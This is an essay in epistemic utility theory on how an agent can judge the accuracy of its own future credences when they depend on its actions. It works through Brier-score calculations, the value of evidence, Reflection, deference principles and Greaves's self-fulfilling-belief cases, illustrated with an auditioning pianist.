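# Judging the Accuracy of One's Own Future Beliefs When They Depend on What One Does

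## What it means for a belief to judge another belief

Epistemic utility theory is a branch of philosophy that treats accuracy as a matter of degree and asks which beliefs an agent should hold if it cares only about their accuracy. It borrows its method from decision theory, the study of rational choice, which compares actions by how good their outcomes would be. Epistemic utility theorists use the same method to compare beliefs by how close they are to the truth. The method is hard to apply when an agent is comparing its own possible future beliefs, and which of them it will hold depends on what it does now.

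Suppose a pianist has an audition in a month and is 60 per cent confident that she will pass. She can send a recording to a former examiner and read his comments. She can work herself up to 90 per cent confidence, knowing that she plays better when she expects to do well. Or she can change how she forms opinions about her playing, for example by training herself to give no weight to praise from friends. Any of these may change how confident she is on the day, and her new confidence may be more or less accurate than her present confidence.

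The examiner's letter changes her evidence. She knows more about her prospects, but the prospects themselves are the same. Working up her confidence changes the facts, because it makes the thing she is confident of more likely, even though she has learned nothing. Retraining changes the believer, since the same compliment from the same friend will now move her less than it used to. Many real actions do more than one of these at once. Playing for the examiner in person, for example, would also have given her an hour's practice. The three are still worth separating, because she can use her present beliefs to anticipate what a letter might contain, but it is less clear that they are a suitable basis for judging a confidence that would alter the result, or a retraining meant to correct the very habits that produced them.

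### Measuring accuracy

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The pianist's credence in passing is 0.6. A credence like that is neither true nor false, so its accuracy depends on how close it is to the truth value, which is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. A scoring rule is a formula that calculates accuracy from a credence and a truth value. The Brier score is one of the most popular, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011). It measures inaccuracy as the squared distance between the credence and the truth value, so lower is better. The pianist's score is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if she passes and 0.6² = 0.36 if she fails. For an agent with credences in several propositions, the total score is the sum of the individual scores.

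She does not know which of the two numbers will apply, but she can average them, weighting each by her credence in the outcome that would produce it. The result is the expected accuracy of the credence, or with the Brier score its expected inaccuracy. This is all it means for one belief to judge another: the weights come from the first belief and the scores from the second. Here the pianist's credence of 0.6 judges itself, and then judges a credence of 0.9:

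0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24

0.6 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.006 + 0.324 = 0.33

High confidence that she will pass carries almost no penalty if she passes and a large one if she fails. She thinks she has a 40 per cent chance of failing, so she expects to score worse at 0.9.

A pianist who already had credence 0.9 would make the opposite judgment. Giving passing a weight of 0.9 and failing a weight of 0.1, she expects an inaccuracy of 0.09 from her own credence and 0.18 from a credence of 0.6. Each pianist prefers her own credence to the other's by the same margin. The low inaccuracy someone expects from her own credence is no reason for anyone else to adopt it, because a person who is certain of passing expects no inaccuracy from herself.

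The equal margins are no accident. Write p for the credence that does the judging and q for the credence under judgment. Then the expected Brier inaccuracy of q is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) does not contain q. It is the inaccuracy the agent expects from being unsure, and for the pianist it is 0.24. The other term, (q − p)², is the expected inaccuracy added by moving from p to q without evidence. It is zero when q equals p and positive everywhere else. A move from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 0.3², or 0.09, and so does a move from 0.6 to 0.3. Small moves add very little, so going from 0.6 to 0.61 adds only 0.0001.

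A scoring rule is usually called proper if every coherent credence (one that obeys the laws of probability) has the best expected score, or ties for it, when the expectation is calculated using that credence. This definition assumes that adopting a credence does not affect the facts. The Brier score is strictly proper because no other credence ties.

### Why squared distance

Plain distance is not a proper measure, though it looks like the more natural one. Under it, the pianist expects an inaccuracy of 0.48 from her own credence of 0.6, 0.42 from 0.9 and 0.40 from certainty. She would therefore expect to become more accurate by becoming certain of success without any new information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* gives a worse case. Suppose exactly one of three propositions is true. Whichever one it is, an agent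 with credence 1/3 in each has a total plain-distance inaccuracy of 4/3, while an agent who rejects every possibility, with credence 0 in all three, has an inaccuracy of only 1. If the distances are squared, the first agent is more accurate, with an inaccuracy of 2/3 against 1.

Plain distance gives bad results, but that alone doesn't explain why squared distance is right, and some defences of the Brier score assume what they need to prove. The encyclopedia criticises Leitgeb and Pettigrew's 2010 derivation of the Brier score on these grounds, because one of its conditions already required straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Williams and Pettigrew later argued from a more basic starting point, Frank Ramsey's remark that someone who will have the same confidence that each yellow toadstool is unwholesome does best to match that confidence to the proportion that are. If two of three toadstools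 are unwholesome, the best single credence is 2/3 under squared distance, as Ramsey thought it should be, but 1 under plain distance. Williams and Pettigrew show that this test, together with the requirements that scores add up and vary smoothly, picks out a family of strictly proper rules that includes the Brier score.

Another argument for propriety appeals to trust. It goes back to David Lewis in 1971, and *Guesswork* (Horowitz 2026) retells it. Suppose the editors of a consumer magazine review other consumer magazines as well as toasters. If they rate a rival magazine above their own, and the rival's editors prefer a different toaster, a reader cannot follow all of their advice. A reader can therefore rely on a source only if it does not recommend a different source over itself. Horowitz adds that self-recommendation is far from sufficient for trust, and that the editors could sensibly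 prefer a magazine with a bigger budget and better tests, because it would have information they lack.

### The assumption about the facts

In the derivation above, the weight on passing is p whatever value q takes. This assumes that the facts and their probabilities do not depend on which credence the agent adopts. Konek and Levinstein call this assumption Ind, for independence, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, and point out that Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the standard theory of practical choice, has the same restriction.

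This no longer holds when the pianist plans to talk herself up. Suppose that at credence 0.9 her chance of passing really would be 0.9. If she weights the outcomes by that chance, the expected inaccuracy of credence 0.9 is 0.09, far below the 0.24 she expects from keeping her current credence. If she keeps her present weights, it is 0.33, so moving to 0.9 still looks like a mistake. The Brier score doesn't determine which weights to use, because it only supplies the numbers to be averaged.

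Sending off the recording can also lead to a credence that she expects to be more accurate than her present one, without any inconsistency. The expected loss of (q − p)² applies to moving to a particular number fixed in advance. When she posts the recording, she does not know what number she will end up with, only that it will tend to be higher if she is going to pass. She can therefore expect "whatever I believe once I have read the letter" to be more accurate than 0.6, while expecting every specific number other than 0.6 to be less accurate. *Justifying conditionalization* (Greaves and Wallace 2006) proves the matching result about how to respond to evidence. Under certain conditions, the only rule that maximizes expected epistemic utility is conditionalization, which says that on learning E, you should move to the credences you previously had on the supposition of E.

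Retraining is harder to classify. The pianist can again describe her later credence without knowing its value, but the weights she would use to assess her new habits come from her old habits. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study the related problem of the conditions under which agents maintain their properties over time.

### Whose credences, and whose values

An expectation needs a set of credences for its weights and a scoring rule for its scores. Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, ask who is supposed to provide them. Either could come from the agent or from the theorist who is assessing the agent. If both come from the agent, the theory resembles ordinary decision theory, which advises people on getting what they want given what they think. If the theorist replaces the agent's scoring rule with a better one, the agent answers to a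 standard of accuracy that she may not share. If the theorist supplies both, the verdict concerns what would in fact be best, whether or not the agent could see it. (Blackwell and Drucker dismiss the remaining combination, the theorist's credences with the agent's values, as too weird to matter here.)

They take both from the agent, because they want to know what rationality requires of her, and because Lewis's argument depends on it. Rating a rival above yourself is embarrassing because you do so by your own judgment. But they argue that Lewis's argument then supports less than people have concluded from it. It rules out having credences and values that together recommend some other credence. A person who cares about plain distance and has credence 0.6 violates that rule, but she could comply by changing either what she cares about or her credence, so the argument does not yet show that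 every acceptable scoring rule must be proper.

James Joyce tried to close that gap in 2009. He argued that any coherent credence could be the right one to hold, since an agent might learn that it matches the objective chances. No acceptable rule, he concluded, should ever make a coherent credence recommend its own replacement. Blackwell and Drucker reply that some coherent credences could never be right. For example, nobody could rationally be certain that there are no beliefs at this moment, whatever the objective chances are.

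Blackwell and Drucker also argue directly against propriety, from the way people correct mistakes. Suppose the examiner's letter arrives and, under the rule the pianist accepts for revising her beliefs, she should move to 0.8. She is tired, misweighs the letter and ends up at 0.5. The next morning she notices the slip. Surely she may now move to 0.8. Yet judged from her 0.5, the move would increase her expected inaccuracy by 0.3², or 0.09, so it is forbidden if she must do what she expects to be most accurate. An obvious reply is that noticing the slip is new evidence, to which she can respond in the ordinary way. They answer that this works only if she was already disposed to defer to what she would have believed without the slip, and they see no reason to require people to foresee their own blunders.

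That seems fair to ordinary people, but it is odd to blame the scoring rule. If we weight the outcomes by 0.8 instead, switching has the better expected Brier score, even though the rule still measures accuracy in the same way. The problem in this case comes from using 0.5 to weight the outcomes after she has good reason to think it is a mistake. The pianist who retrains herself creates the same problem deliberately and on a larger scale.

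### Closeness or true guesses

In her book, Horowitz disputes the definition of accuracy used so far, closeness to the truth. On her account, credences are accurate insofar as they license true guesses. Suppose a person must choose one of two propositions and aims only to choose a true one. Their credences license them to pick whichever they are more confident of. The choice counts for or against their accuracy only when exactly one of the propositions is true.

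It is not obvious how this can distinguish a credence of 0.8 in rain from a credence of 0.6, since both license the guess that it will rain. Horowitz answers by asking more questions. Suppose the choice is between rain and heads on a coin with a known 0.7 chance of heads. The person with credence 0.8 guesses rain and the person with credence 0.6 guesses heads, so if it rains and the coin lands tails, only the first is right. Horowitz credits Gabrielle Kerbel with showing that comparisons across coins of every bias can yield a strictly proper scoring rule. In the simplest version, the biases are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the frequency of error is exactly half the Brier inaccuracy. If it rains, an agent with credence q guesses wrong when the coin's chance of heads is above q and it lands tails, which happens with frequency (1 − q)²/2. If it stays dry, the corresponding frequency is q²/2.

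The closeness and guessing accounts differ for people with few opinions. Horowitz imagines Tim and Jim, who have credences only about rain, Tim at 0.8 and Jim at 0.6. They would make the same guess on any question, so if it rains, Tim's guesses are no better than Jim's. She replies that a credence of 0.8 in a truth is still more accurate in the abstract, because when paired with any possible credence in a falsehood, it licenses true guesses at least as often as 0.6 does, and sometimes more often. She accepts that this is weaker than what the closeness account delivers. On the guessing account, a pianist whose only opinions were about passing and failing would lose nothing by drifting from 0.6 to 0.9. For anyone with a normal stock of opinions, including opinions about coins, the drift counts as a loss of accuracy on either account, but the exact figure of 0.09 depends on measuring closeness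 by squared distance.

### Four views

Philosophers and decision theorists have given four main answers to how an agent should use present beliefs to judge later ones. On the learning view, an agent can trust a later credence formed by conditionalizing on new evidence. On the consequence view, an agent should score a credence by how accurate it would be if the agent adopted it, including any effect that adopting it would have on the facts. On the fit view, an agent should score a credence by how well it matches the world as the agent now takes it to be, and give it no credit for changing the world to match. On the fixed-point view, an agent should hold a credence only if it is still the right one given that the agent holds it.

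## Trusting future beliefs that come from learning

The case for using present beliefs to rank later ones is strongest on the learning view. Suppose the pianist, still 60 per cent confident of passing her audition, can send her recording to one of two examiners, who will reply only "pass" or "fail". Whether she is going to pass or fail, the first examiner has an 80 per cent chance of predicting the result correctly and the second has a 70 per cent chance. Both are free, and neither reply will affect how she plays.

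The first examiner's verdict will be favourable with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. The first product, 0.48, covers the cases where she passes, so conditionalizing on a favourable verdict would take her to 0.48/0.56, or about 0.857. An unfavourable verdict would take her to 0.12/0.44, or about 0.273. Before she sends anything, she can average the inaccuracy q(1 − q) that she would expect at each of these credences:

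0.56 × 0.857 × 0.143 + 0.44 × 0.273 × 0.727 ≈ 0.156

Her expected inaccuracy if she asks nobody is 0.24. The same sum for the second examiner gives about 0.203.

| | First examiner (80%) | Second examiner (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a favourable verdict | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Credence after a favourable verdict | 0.857 | 0.778 |
| Credence after an unfavourable verdict | 0.273 | 0.391 |
| Average later credence | 0.6 | 0.6 |
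| Expected inaccuracy | 0.156 | 0.203 |

Her average later credence is 0.6 with either examiner, so she can't expect to cheer herself up by writing to one of them. But she can expect her credence to move in the right direction. With the first examiner, it will average 0.74 if she is going to pass and 0.39 if she is going to fail. Moving from p to q without evidence would add (q − p)² to her expected inaccuracy, but conditionalizing lowers it by the average of (q − p)², which is 0.084 for the first examiner and 0.037 for the second.

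Every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score, ranks the first examiner above the second. Anyone holding the first examiner's verdict could imitate the second's by rolling a die and reversing the verdict on a six, since 5/6 × 0.8 + 1/6 × 0.2 = 0.7. The second verdict is therefore no better than the first with noise added. But if one examiner were good at spotting certain failures and the other at spotting certain successes, neither could imitate the other, and two strictly proper rules might rank them differently.

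### Why free evidence looks worth having

The statistician I. J. Good published the practical version of the general result in 1967. Someone who can look at free evidence before choosing among several acts never expects to do worse by looking. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. The version for accuracy uses techniques that Peter Brown and Graham Oddie developed, and *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) sets out Brown's argument in a few lines.

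Let c be the pianist's present credences, c_E the credences she would reach by conditionalizing on E, and I(q, w) the inaccuracy of credences q if w is how the world is. The proof starts with a single possible piece of evidence E. Since the scoring rule is proper, c_E does at least as well as c when c_E supplies the weights:

Σ c(w | E) · I(c_E, w) ≤ Σ c(w | E) · I(c, w), summing over the worlds w in E.

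Multiplying both sides by c(E) turns each weight c(w | E) into c(w), her present credence in w:

Σ c(w) · I(c_E, w) ≤ Σ c(w) · I(c, w), again over the worlds in E.

We can add up these inequalities for every E she might learn. If exactly one of the possible Es is true in each world, the sum counts each world once. The left side is then the inaccuracy she now expects from looking and conditionalizing, and the right side is the inaccuracy she expects from keeping her current beliefs. With a strictly proper rule, the expected inaccuracy of looking is strictly lower if there is any chance that looking will change her beliefs.

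If we replace c on the right with any other credences she might plan to adopt on learning E, we get Greaves and Wallace's theorem that no other plan does better than conditionalizing. These results are about plans, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* is about the moment when the letter has arrived. It shows that if she keeps her original weights but counts only the worlds where E is true, conditionalizing on E has the best expected score.

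Good's result also holds for some uncertain evidence. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends it to people who learn nothing for certain, such as a pianist who glimpses the letter in bad light and becomes 90 per cent sure that it is favourable. The result can fail, however, for people who give extra weight to bad outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Campbell-Moore and Salow have shown that such people must sometimes decline free evidence, even when they care only about accuracy.

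The proof also assumes that what the pianist learns is true, that she can tell which of the possible Es she has learned, that she will conditionalize, and that her weights c(w) are the same whether she looks or not. The rest of this section is about what happens when one of these assumptions fails.

### Reflection

In 1984, Bas van Fraassen proposed a general principle called Reflection. Given that your later credence in something will be r, your present credence in it should be r. A pianist who consults the first examiner satisfies this principle automatically. Her later credence will be 0.857 only if the verdict is favourable, and her present credence given a favourable verdict is already 0.857.

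Van Fraassen meant the principle to cover every rational agent, and he argued, among other things, that a bookmaker can exploit anyone who violates it. Suppose the pianist plans to talk herself up. She thinks there is an even chance that this will raise her credence in passing to 0.9, and she is sure that it won't affect her playing, so her credence in passing, given that she reaches 0.9, is still 0.6. A bookmaker agrees to buy from her, for 60p, a bet that pays £1 if she passes, but the sale goes through only if she reaches 0.9. If she does, he sells the bet back to her for 90p, and she loses 30p however she plays. Beforehand, he also sells her, for 10p, a bet that pays 20p if she reaches 0.9. Overall she loses 20p if the talk works and 10p if it doesn't, even though she considered each trade fair when she made it.

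David Christensen replied that a bookmaker could do the same to a married couple who disagree, and nobody thinks that spouses must have the same credences. His own counterexample to Reflection is a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone who expects to take it this evening should not conclude that he will probably be able to fly, and he can sensibly disagree with what he will believe then.

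William Talbott's counterexample to Reflection involves ordinary forgetting instead of a drug. He knows that he had spaghetti for dinner tonight. In a year he will have forgotten, and if he has spaghetti one night in ten, his credence that he had it tonight will be about 0.1. Reflection requires his current credence, on the supposition that his later credence will be 0.1, to be 0.1 as well. His later credence will be a reasonable response to what he remembers then, but he has better information now.

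A weaker principle in the same spirit requires only that present credences be some weighted average of the possible later ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Richard Pettigrew's proof that anyone who violates it could have had a lower total inaccuracy across their present and later credences, whatever the facts turn out to be. Talbott violates it because his present credence is 1 and his possible later ones are all below 1. If he and his later self both had credence 0.55, their inaccuracies would add up to 0.405 if he ate spaghetti and 0.605 if he didn't, against 0.81 and 1.01 with his actual credences. But he could get that improvement only by becoming unsure of something he knows, so someone who expects to forget should not use the theorem to set their present credences, even though it is correct.

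Ray Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* (2009) restricts Reflection to agents who are certain that they will conditionalize on true evidence. With some further idealizations, such as that agents know their own credences, the restricted principle follows from the laws of probability, as it did for the pianist and the examiner. Briggs also distinguishes cases where a bookmaker's profit reveals incoherence from cases where it reveals only self-doubt, which is less of a fault. I think this is right, but it leaves Reflection with little use. An agent cannot use the restricted principle to decide when to trust her future credences, because to apply it she must already be certain that they will come from learning.

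### Not knowing what one's evidence is

Some evidence is hard to identify even for someone who reasons perfectly. *A modesty proposal* (Carr 2019) simplifies an example from Timothy Williamson in which Jane glances at an unmarked clock whose minute hand moves in one-minute steps. She can tell where the hand is only to within a minute either way. If it is at 21, her evidence is that it is at 20, 21 or 22, and she gives each position credence 1/3. But if it were at 20, her evidence would be that it was at 19, 20 or 21, and if it were at 22, her evidence would be that it was at 21, 22 or 23. She therefore has credence 2/3 that her evidence is something other than what it is.

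This can make true evidence harmful. Suppose Jane wonders whether the hand is at an even minute. Her credence is 0.5, so her inaccuracy is 0.25. If the hand is at 20, two of her three remaining possibilities are odd, so her credence in "even" drops to 1/3. If it is at 21, her credence in "even" rises to 2/3. Wherever the hand is, her inaccuracy rises to (2/3)², or about 0.44, and she can work this out before she looks. The proof of the value of evidence does not apply because the things she might learn overlap.

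Another oddity, which Bernhard Salow pointed out, is that overlapping evidence would let people steer their own inquiries. Suppose that a talk with her teacher would make the pianist certain of passing if she is going to pass. If she is going to fail, it would leave her credence at 0.6, and she would be unable to tell that she had missed out on good news. The talk cannot lower her credence, and on average it would raise it to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. Salow argues that nobody can rationally seek reassurance in this way, and concludes that people must always be able to tell what their evidence is. If the pianist could tell, she would know from the lack of good news that she was going to fail.

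These two cases count against treating an unchanged average as the mark of honest learning. Jane's average later credence in "even" is still exactly 0.5, yet looking makes her less accurate. The pianist's average rises from 0.6 to 0.84, but her expected inaccuracy falls from 0.24 to 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.144, so by her current estimate the talk is worth having even though it is biased.

Miriam Schoenfield showed that to maximize expected accuracy in such cases, the agent should plan to conditionalize on the fact that she received the evidence, not just on the evidence itself. Jane's evidence is different at every position of the hand, so she should plan to become certain of the exact minute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dmitri Gallow doubts that such plans are available to someone who can't tell what her evidence is. That seems a fair objection in the case of an unmarked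 clock.

Carr objects to Schoenfield's conclusion because it rules out a kind of modesty that looks reasonable. In her own drug case, a reliable friend tells Jane that her tea almost certainly contained something that makes people's credences too high or too low for their evidence. Jane was not drugged, but she can't tell. She has no reason to raise or lower her credence of 0.5, but she should still be unsure whether 0.5 is the rational response to her evidence.

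Carr attributes the problem to a mismatch in Greaves and Wallace's setup. They score a credence even at worlds where the agent does not hold it, but they fix her evidence at each world as what she would receive there. Carr proposes treating the world and the evidence separately, so that Jane spreads her credence over pairs of a position and a piece of evidence true at that position. Dividing her credence equally among three positions then maximizes expected accuracy.

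This makes room for modesty, but it helps less with predicting accuracy. On Carr's equal weighting of the pairs, Jane expects an inaccuracy of 2/9, or about 0.22, on the question of even or odd, so looking seems to improve on 0.25. But she knows how the clock and her eyes work, and can deduce from this that looking will leave her with an inaccuracy of 0.44. Carr leaves the interpretation of the pairs open, and they may be a good way to assess whether an update is rational, but they are not a good way for Jane to decide whether to look.

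### Trusting without matching

If people can be unsure whether their later credences are the right ones, they need a weaker standard than Reflection. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, look for a standard that applies to any source a person might defer to, including her own later credences. They call a source modest if it is not certain that its own opinions are the ones to defer to. Reflection cannot hold for a modest source, because when you suppose that a particular set of opinions is the expert one, you are certain that it is, while a modest source with those opinions is not.

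The usual repair is to match the opinions the source would have if it learned that it was the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak. Suppose someone is evenly divided between two possibilities, and a source gives credence 0.2 to whichever is true. If the source learned that it was the expert, it would become certain of the truth, so the repaired principle is satisfied. But anyone who let this source place her bets would lose every time. Jane's credences about even and odd minutes have the same defect.

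Their own proposal is that you defer to a source when, for every possible decision, you prefer to have the choice made using its credences rather than yours. Suppose the source gives credence 0.9 to the first possibility when the first is true, and 0.8 to the second when the second is true. The source is modest, but in both cases it is closer to the truth than an even split, so you should let it decide. They prove that this preference is equivalent to a principle they call Total Trust, which says that for any numerical quantity, such as the payoff of a bet, your estimate is at least t on the supposition that the source's estimate is at least t.

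They also work out which sources deserve this trust. Each credence that might be the expert one must be a weighted average of what it would become given the information that it is the expert one and the other candidates to which it gives some probability. In the good example, the credence of 0.9 in the first possibility would become 1 given that information, and the other candidate is 0.2, so 0.9 lies between them. In the bad example, the credence of 0.2 would become 1 and the other candidate is 0.8, so 0.2 lies outside the range. A source can therefore deserve trust even if doubts about its own reasoning pull its credence towards the alternatives, as long as they don't pull it past them.

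The link between trust and accuracy depends on how many ways of measuring accuracy one allows. An earlier theorem of Levinstein's concerns a kind of trust that requires only that, if you suppose the source's credence in a proposition is at least t, your own is at least t. You trust the source in this way exactly when you expect it to be at least as accurate as you on every standard strictly proper scoring rule. Such trust isn't enough for deferring to the source on every decision. Dorst and colleagues describe a bet that pays 29 in one state and loses 3 or 13 in two others. All of the source's possible credences favour taking the bet, but the person deferring expects to lose 0.26 on it, even though she trusts the source about every proposition. To make accuracy and decisions agree fully, they have to score estimates of quantities as well as credences in propositions.

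Expecting a better Brier score is weaker still. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the pianist will be tired, misread the first examiner's verdict as its opposite and never notice. If she reads the letter, her expected inaccuracy is about 0.224, which is still better than the 0.24 she expects if she leaves it unopened. But if she ends up with a credence of 0.857 that she will pass, her current beliefs put the chance at only 0.76. She would then be willing to pay 80p for a bet that they value at 76p. So she should read the letter but not bet on the result afterwards. If the chance of a misreading is above about 25 per cent, she does better on the Brier score by leaving the letter unopened.

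A source can be overconfident in places and still deserve trust. A LessWrong post, *Local Trust*, describes a forecaster, Alice, who is sometimes overconfident. When she announces a 75 per cent chance, your own credence should be only 70 per cent. You would still do better to let her choose for you than to choose using the credences you had before hearing her forecast. This is possible because the principle groups together all her forecasts of 75 per cent or more, and she can be cautious enough in the higher ones to make up for her overconfidence at 75. The best option is to hear her forecast and then use your own corrected figure.

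Before that work, Dorst's *Evidence* had argued that many puzzles about evidence concerning one's own reasoning are failures of the value of evidence. This is a better foundation for the learning view than Reflection. The pianist must use what she believes now to form an opinion about how accurate her later credences are likely to be. She doesn't need to be certain that she will reason perfectly, or to match her current opinions to whatever she will later think.

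### When asking is a sign or a cause

The proof also assumed that the pianist's weights are the same whether or not she looks. In 1990 Patrick Maher showed that this causes trouble for causal decision theory when gathering evidence is a symptom of something bad. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would bring about and ignores what it merely indicates.

Suppose that a hidden fault in technique makes pianists both more likely to fail and more likely to send off recordings, though sending a recording has no effect on whether they pass. A pianist thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she will send one, and her credence in passing is 0.6 overall but 0.3 conditional on sending. If she sends a recording to the second examiner, she will update on both his verdict and the fact that she sent it, and her credence in passing will end up at either 0.5 or 0.155. A causal decision theorist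 weights the outcomes by her present credence of 0.6, which gives an expected inaccuracy of 0.270. If she doesn't send a recording, her credence will be 0.633, with an expected inaccuracy of 0.241. So she should turn down the second examiner's verdict, even though it is free and relevant. The first examiner would still be worth asking, with an expected inaccuracy of 0.198, because his verdict is strong enough evidence to outweigh the distortion from updating on the fact that she sent the recording.

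Evidential decision theory weights outcomes by their probability given the act. Expected inaccuracy is then 0.181 for sending the recording and 0.232 for not sending it, so someone who cares only about accuracy should send it. Someone who cares about passing should not, because sending it is evidence against passing. The recommendation about accuracy is stranger under causal decision theory: the pianist should avoid the examiner so that she won't later take account of the fact that she asked. If she could arrange to ignore that fact and update on the verdict alone, her expected inaccuracy under causal decision theory would be 0.203, and she could send the recording.

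In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim and examines what the proof assumes. The proof's first step uses Savage's formula for expected utility, which assumes independence. Many ways of gathering evidence violate that assumption because they also interfere with the world.

In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) build a framework in which each action can set the values of some variables and let the agent observe others. She is unsure which causal model of the world is true, but her actions don't affect which one is. When she observes something, she multiplies her credence in each causal model by the probability of that observation under that model, given her intervention, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Her choice of intervention is not evidence about the causal model, so Maher's problem can't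 arise, and she can learn in the ordinary way how the facts depend on her actions while changing those facts.

What an agent can expect to learn depends on the models she takes seriously. Halpern and colleagues tell the story of a colonial governor in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. People began breeding cobras, and escaped snakes made the problem worse. The governor had given no credence to any model in which this could happen, so he could not have included it in a calculation of expected accuracy. Halpern and colleagues handle such surprises by specifying what an agent would believe after an observation she had thought impossible, without assuming that she can foresee it. They also show that her beliefs may never become correct, even after infinitely many rounds.

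In the pianist's case, we can calculate the effects of acting and learning separately. Suppose she plays for the first examiner in person, and the practice raises her chance of passing from 0.6 to 0.7. His verdict is still right 80 per cent of the time. Her average later credence is now 0.7, and her expected inaccuracy is about 0.143, compared with 0.24 if she stays at home. The practice accounts for 0.03 of the improvement, because an outcome with probability 0.7 is easier to predict than one with probability 0.6. The other 0.067 comes from the verdict, and the value-of-evidence theorem covers only this part. An act that made her almost certain to pass would give her a lower expected inaccuracy than either examiner's verdict could, even if she learned nothing about her playing.

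## Judging a belief by what would be true if it were held

In that example, practice improved the pianist's expected accuracy by changing her chances. On the consequence view, a belief that changes her chances deserves the same credit. In 2013 Hilary Greaves tested this idea on five invented cases in which what people believe affects, or is a sign of, what is true. Most later arguments concern her cases or similar ones.

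For a single proposition, the calculation is the earlier one with a new weight. Let x be the probability of the proposition if the agent adopts credence q. The expected Brier inaccuracy of q is then

x(1 − q)² + (1 − x)q².

Unlike the agent's present credence p, which Konek and Levinstein defend keeping as the weight, x can change with q.

There are two ways to find x, one for each of the main decision theories. On the evidential version, x is the agent's credence in the proposition conditional on her adopting q. On the causal version, x is the chance the proposition would have if she adopted q, and if she isn't sure how the chance depends on her credence, she averages over the possibilities. For credences in many propositions, with c for present credences and I for inaccuracy as before, the two versions are

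Evidential: Σ c(w | she adopts q) · I(q, w), summing over the worlds w

The causal expectation of I(q, w) is Σ c(K) · Ch_K(w if she adopted q) · I(q, w), summed over w and over the hypotheses K about how the chances depend on what she believes.

The two agree when a belief is connected to the facts only by affecting them, but they can differ when the belief is merely a sign of the facts.

### Beliefs that alter their own chances

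In Promotion, Alice is hoping for a better job, and her insecure boss prefers people who lack confidence. She is useless at pretending. If her credence that she will get the job is q, her chance of getting it is 1 − q. The expected inaccuracy of q is therefore

(1 − q)³ + q³ = 1 − 3q + 3q²,

which is lowest at q = 1/2, where it is 0.25. If she is certain of promotion, she is sure not to get it, and if she is certain of failure, she is sure to succeed, so either way she scores 1. At 1/2 her credence matches her chance, and she has no reason to move.

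In Leap, confidence helps. Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of clearing it is equal to his credence that he will. Now x = q, and the expected inaccuracy is

q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q).

This is 0.25 at 1/2 and falls to zero at both 0 and 1. Bob should therefore be certain that he will make it or certain that he won't. The two are equally accurate, though he presumably has other reasons to prefer the first. A pianist whose chances always matched her confidence would gain as much accuracy by lowering her confidence to 0.1 as by raising it to 0.9.

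Greaves thought this was the right verdict on Leap, because only the extreme credences are sure to match the truth exactly. Carr argues against it in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*. In her example, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will do it. Suppose that before hearing this, your credence that you would do the handstand, conditional on the teacher's claim, was 0.5. If you conditionalize on the claim, your credence will be 0.5, but on either version of the consequence view you should instead move to 0 or 1. Greaves and Wallace's theorem doesn't rule out that move, because here your credence affects the facts.

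A defender of the consequence view could reply that an even credence was never a reasonable starting point, and that a rational person would have had a credence of 0 or 1 on that supposition all along. Carr gives three reasons to reject this. First, you might have excellent evidence, such as a neuroscientist's brain scan, that you will be unsure in this situation, so you should also be unsure whether you will manage the handstand. Second, the teacher's news is symmetrical between success and failure, which makes an even credence look at least permissible. Third, it would be odd if the same evidence supported both complete certainty and complete disbelief, but nothing in between.

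The argument from symmetry seems the strongest. A consequence theorist can accept the brain scan's forecast of your credence and still insist that you would have been more accurate with another. The third reason can be answered by claiming only that either extreme would turn out to be accurate, not that the evidence supports both. But anyone who gives this answer concedes Carr's main point, that the credence your evidence supports can differ from the one that would be most accurate if you held it.

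Measuring a credence's distance from the objective chance, instead of from the truth, would make every credence in the handstand case perfect, including 0.5. Carr shows that the problem then arises in other cases. Suppose that your credence in something will make its chance 0.5 higher or lower than the credence itself, unless your credence is 0.79, in which case the chance will also be 0.79. Only 0.79 matches the chance, but this hardly means that the evidence supports 0.79.

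The consequence view also requires people to be certain what their own credences are. If the pianist adopts a credence of 0.6 that she will pass, she then has that credence, so doubting that she has it can only make her less accurate. Carr thinks this requirement is too strict, since introspection is fallible and a psychologist could give the pianist good evidence that she is wrong about her own credence.

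### Beliefs that are only signs

The two versions of the view differ on what one should believe in a case called Embezzlement. Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague has been stealing from their employer. The colleague, who is very good at predicting what Charlie believes, has had access to some files. If he predicted that her credence in his guilt would be q, there was a chance of q that he would scramble the files, leaving each statement in them as likely to be false as true. If he left the files alone, everything in them is true. Charlie has read n statements from the files and must settle on credences in them and in her colleague's guilt.

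Assuming that his predictions are perfect keeps the numbers simple. If Charlie is certain that he is guilty, she should expect the files to be worthless. Her inaccuracy is then 0 on the question of guilt and at best 0.25 on each statement, which she gets with a credence of 1/2. If she is certain that he is innocent, her inaccuracy is 1 on the question of guilt and 0 on every statement. The evidential version therefore implies that she should believe he is innocent if she has read more than four statements, even though she has proof that he did it.

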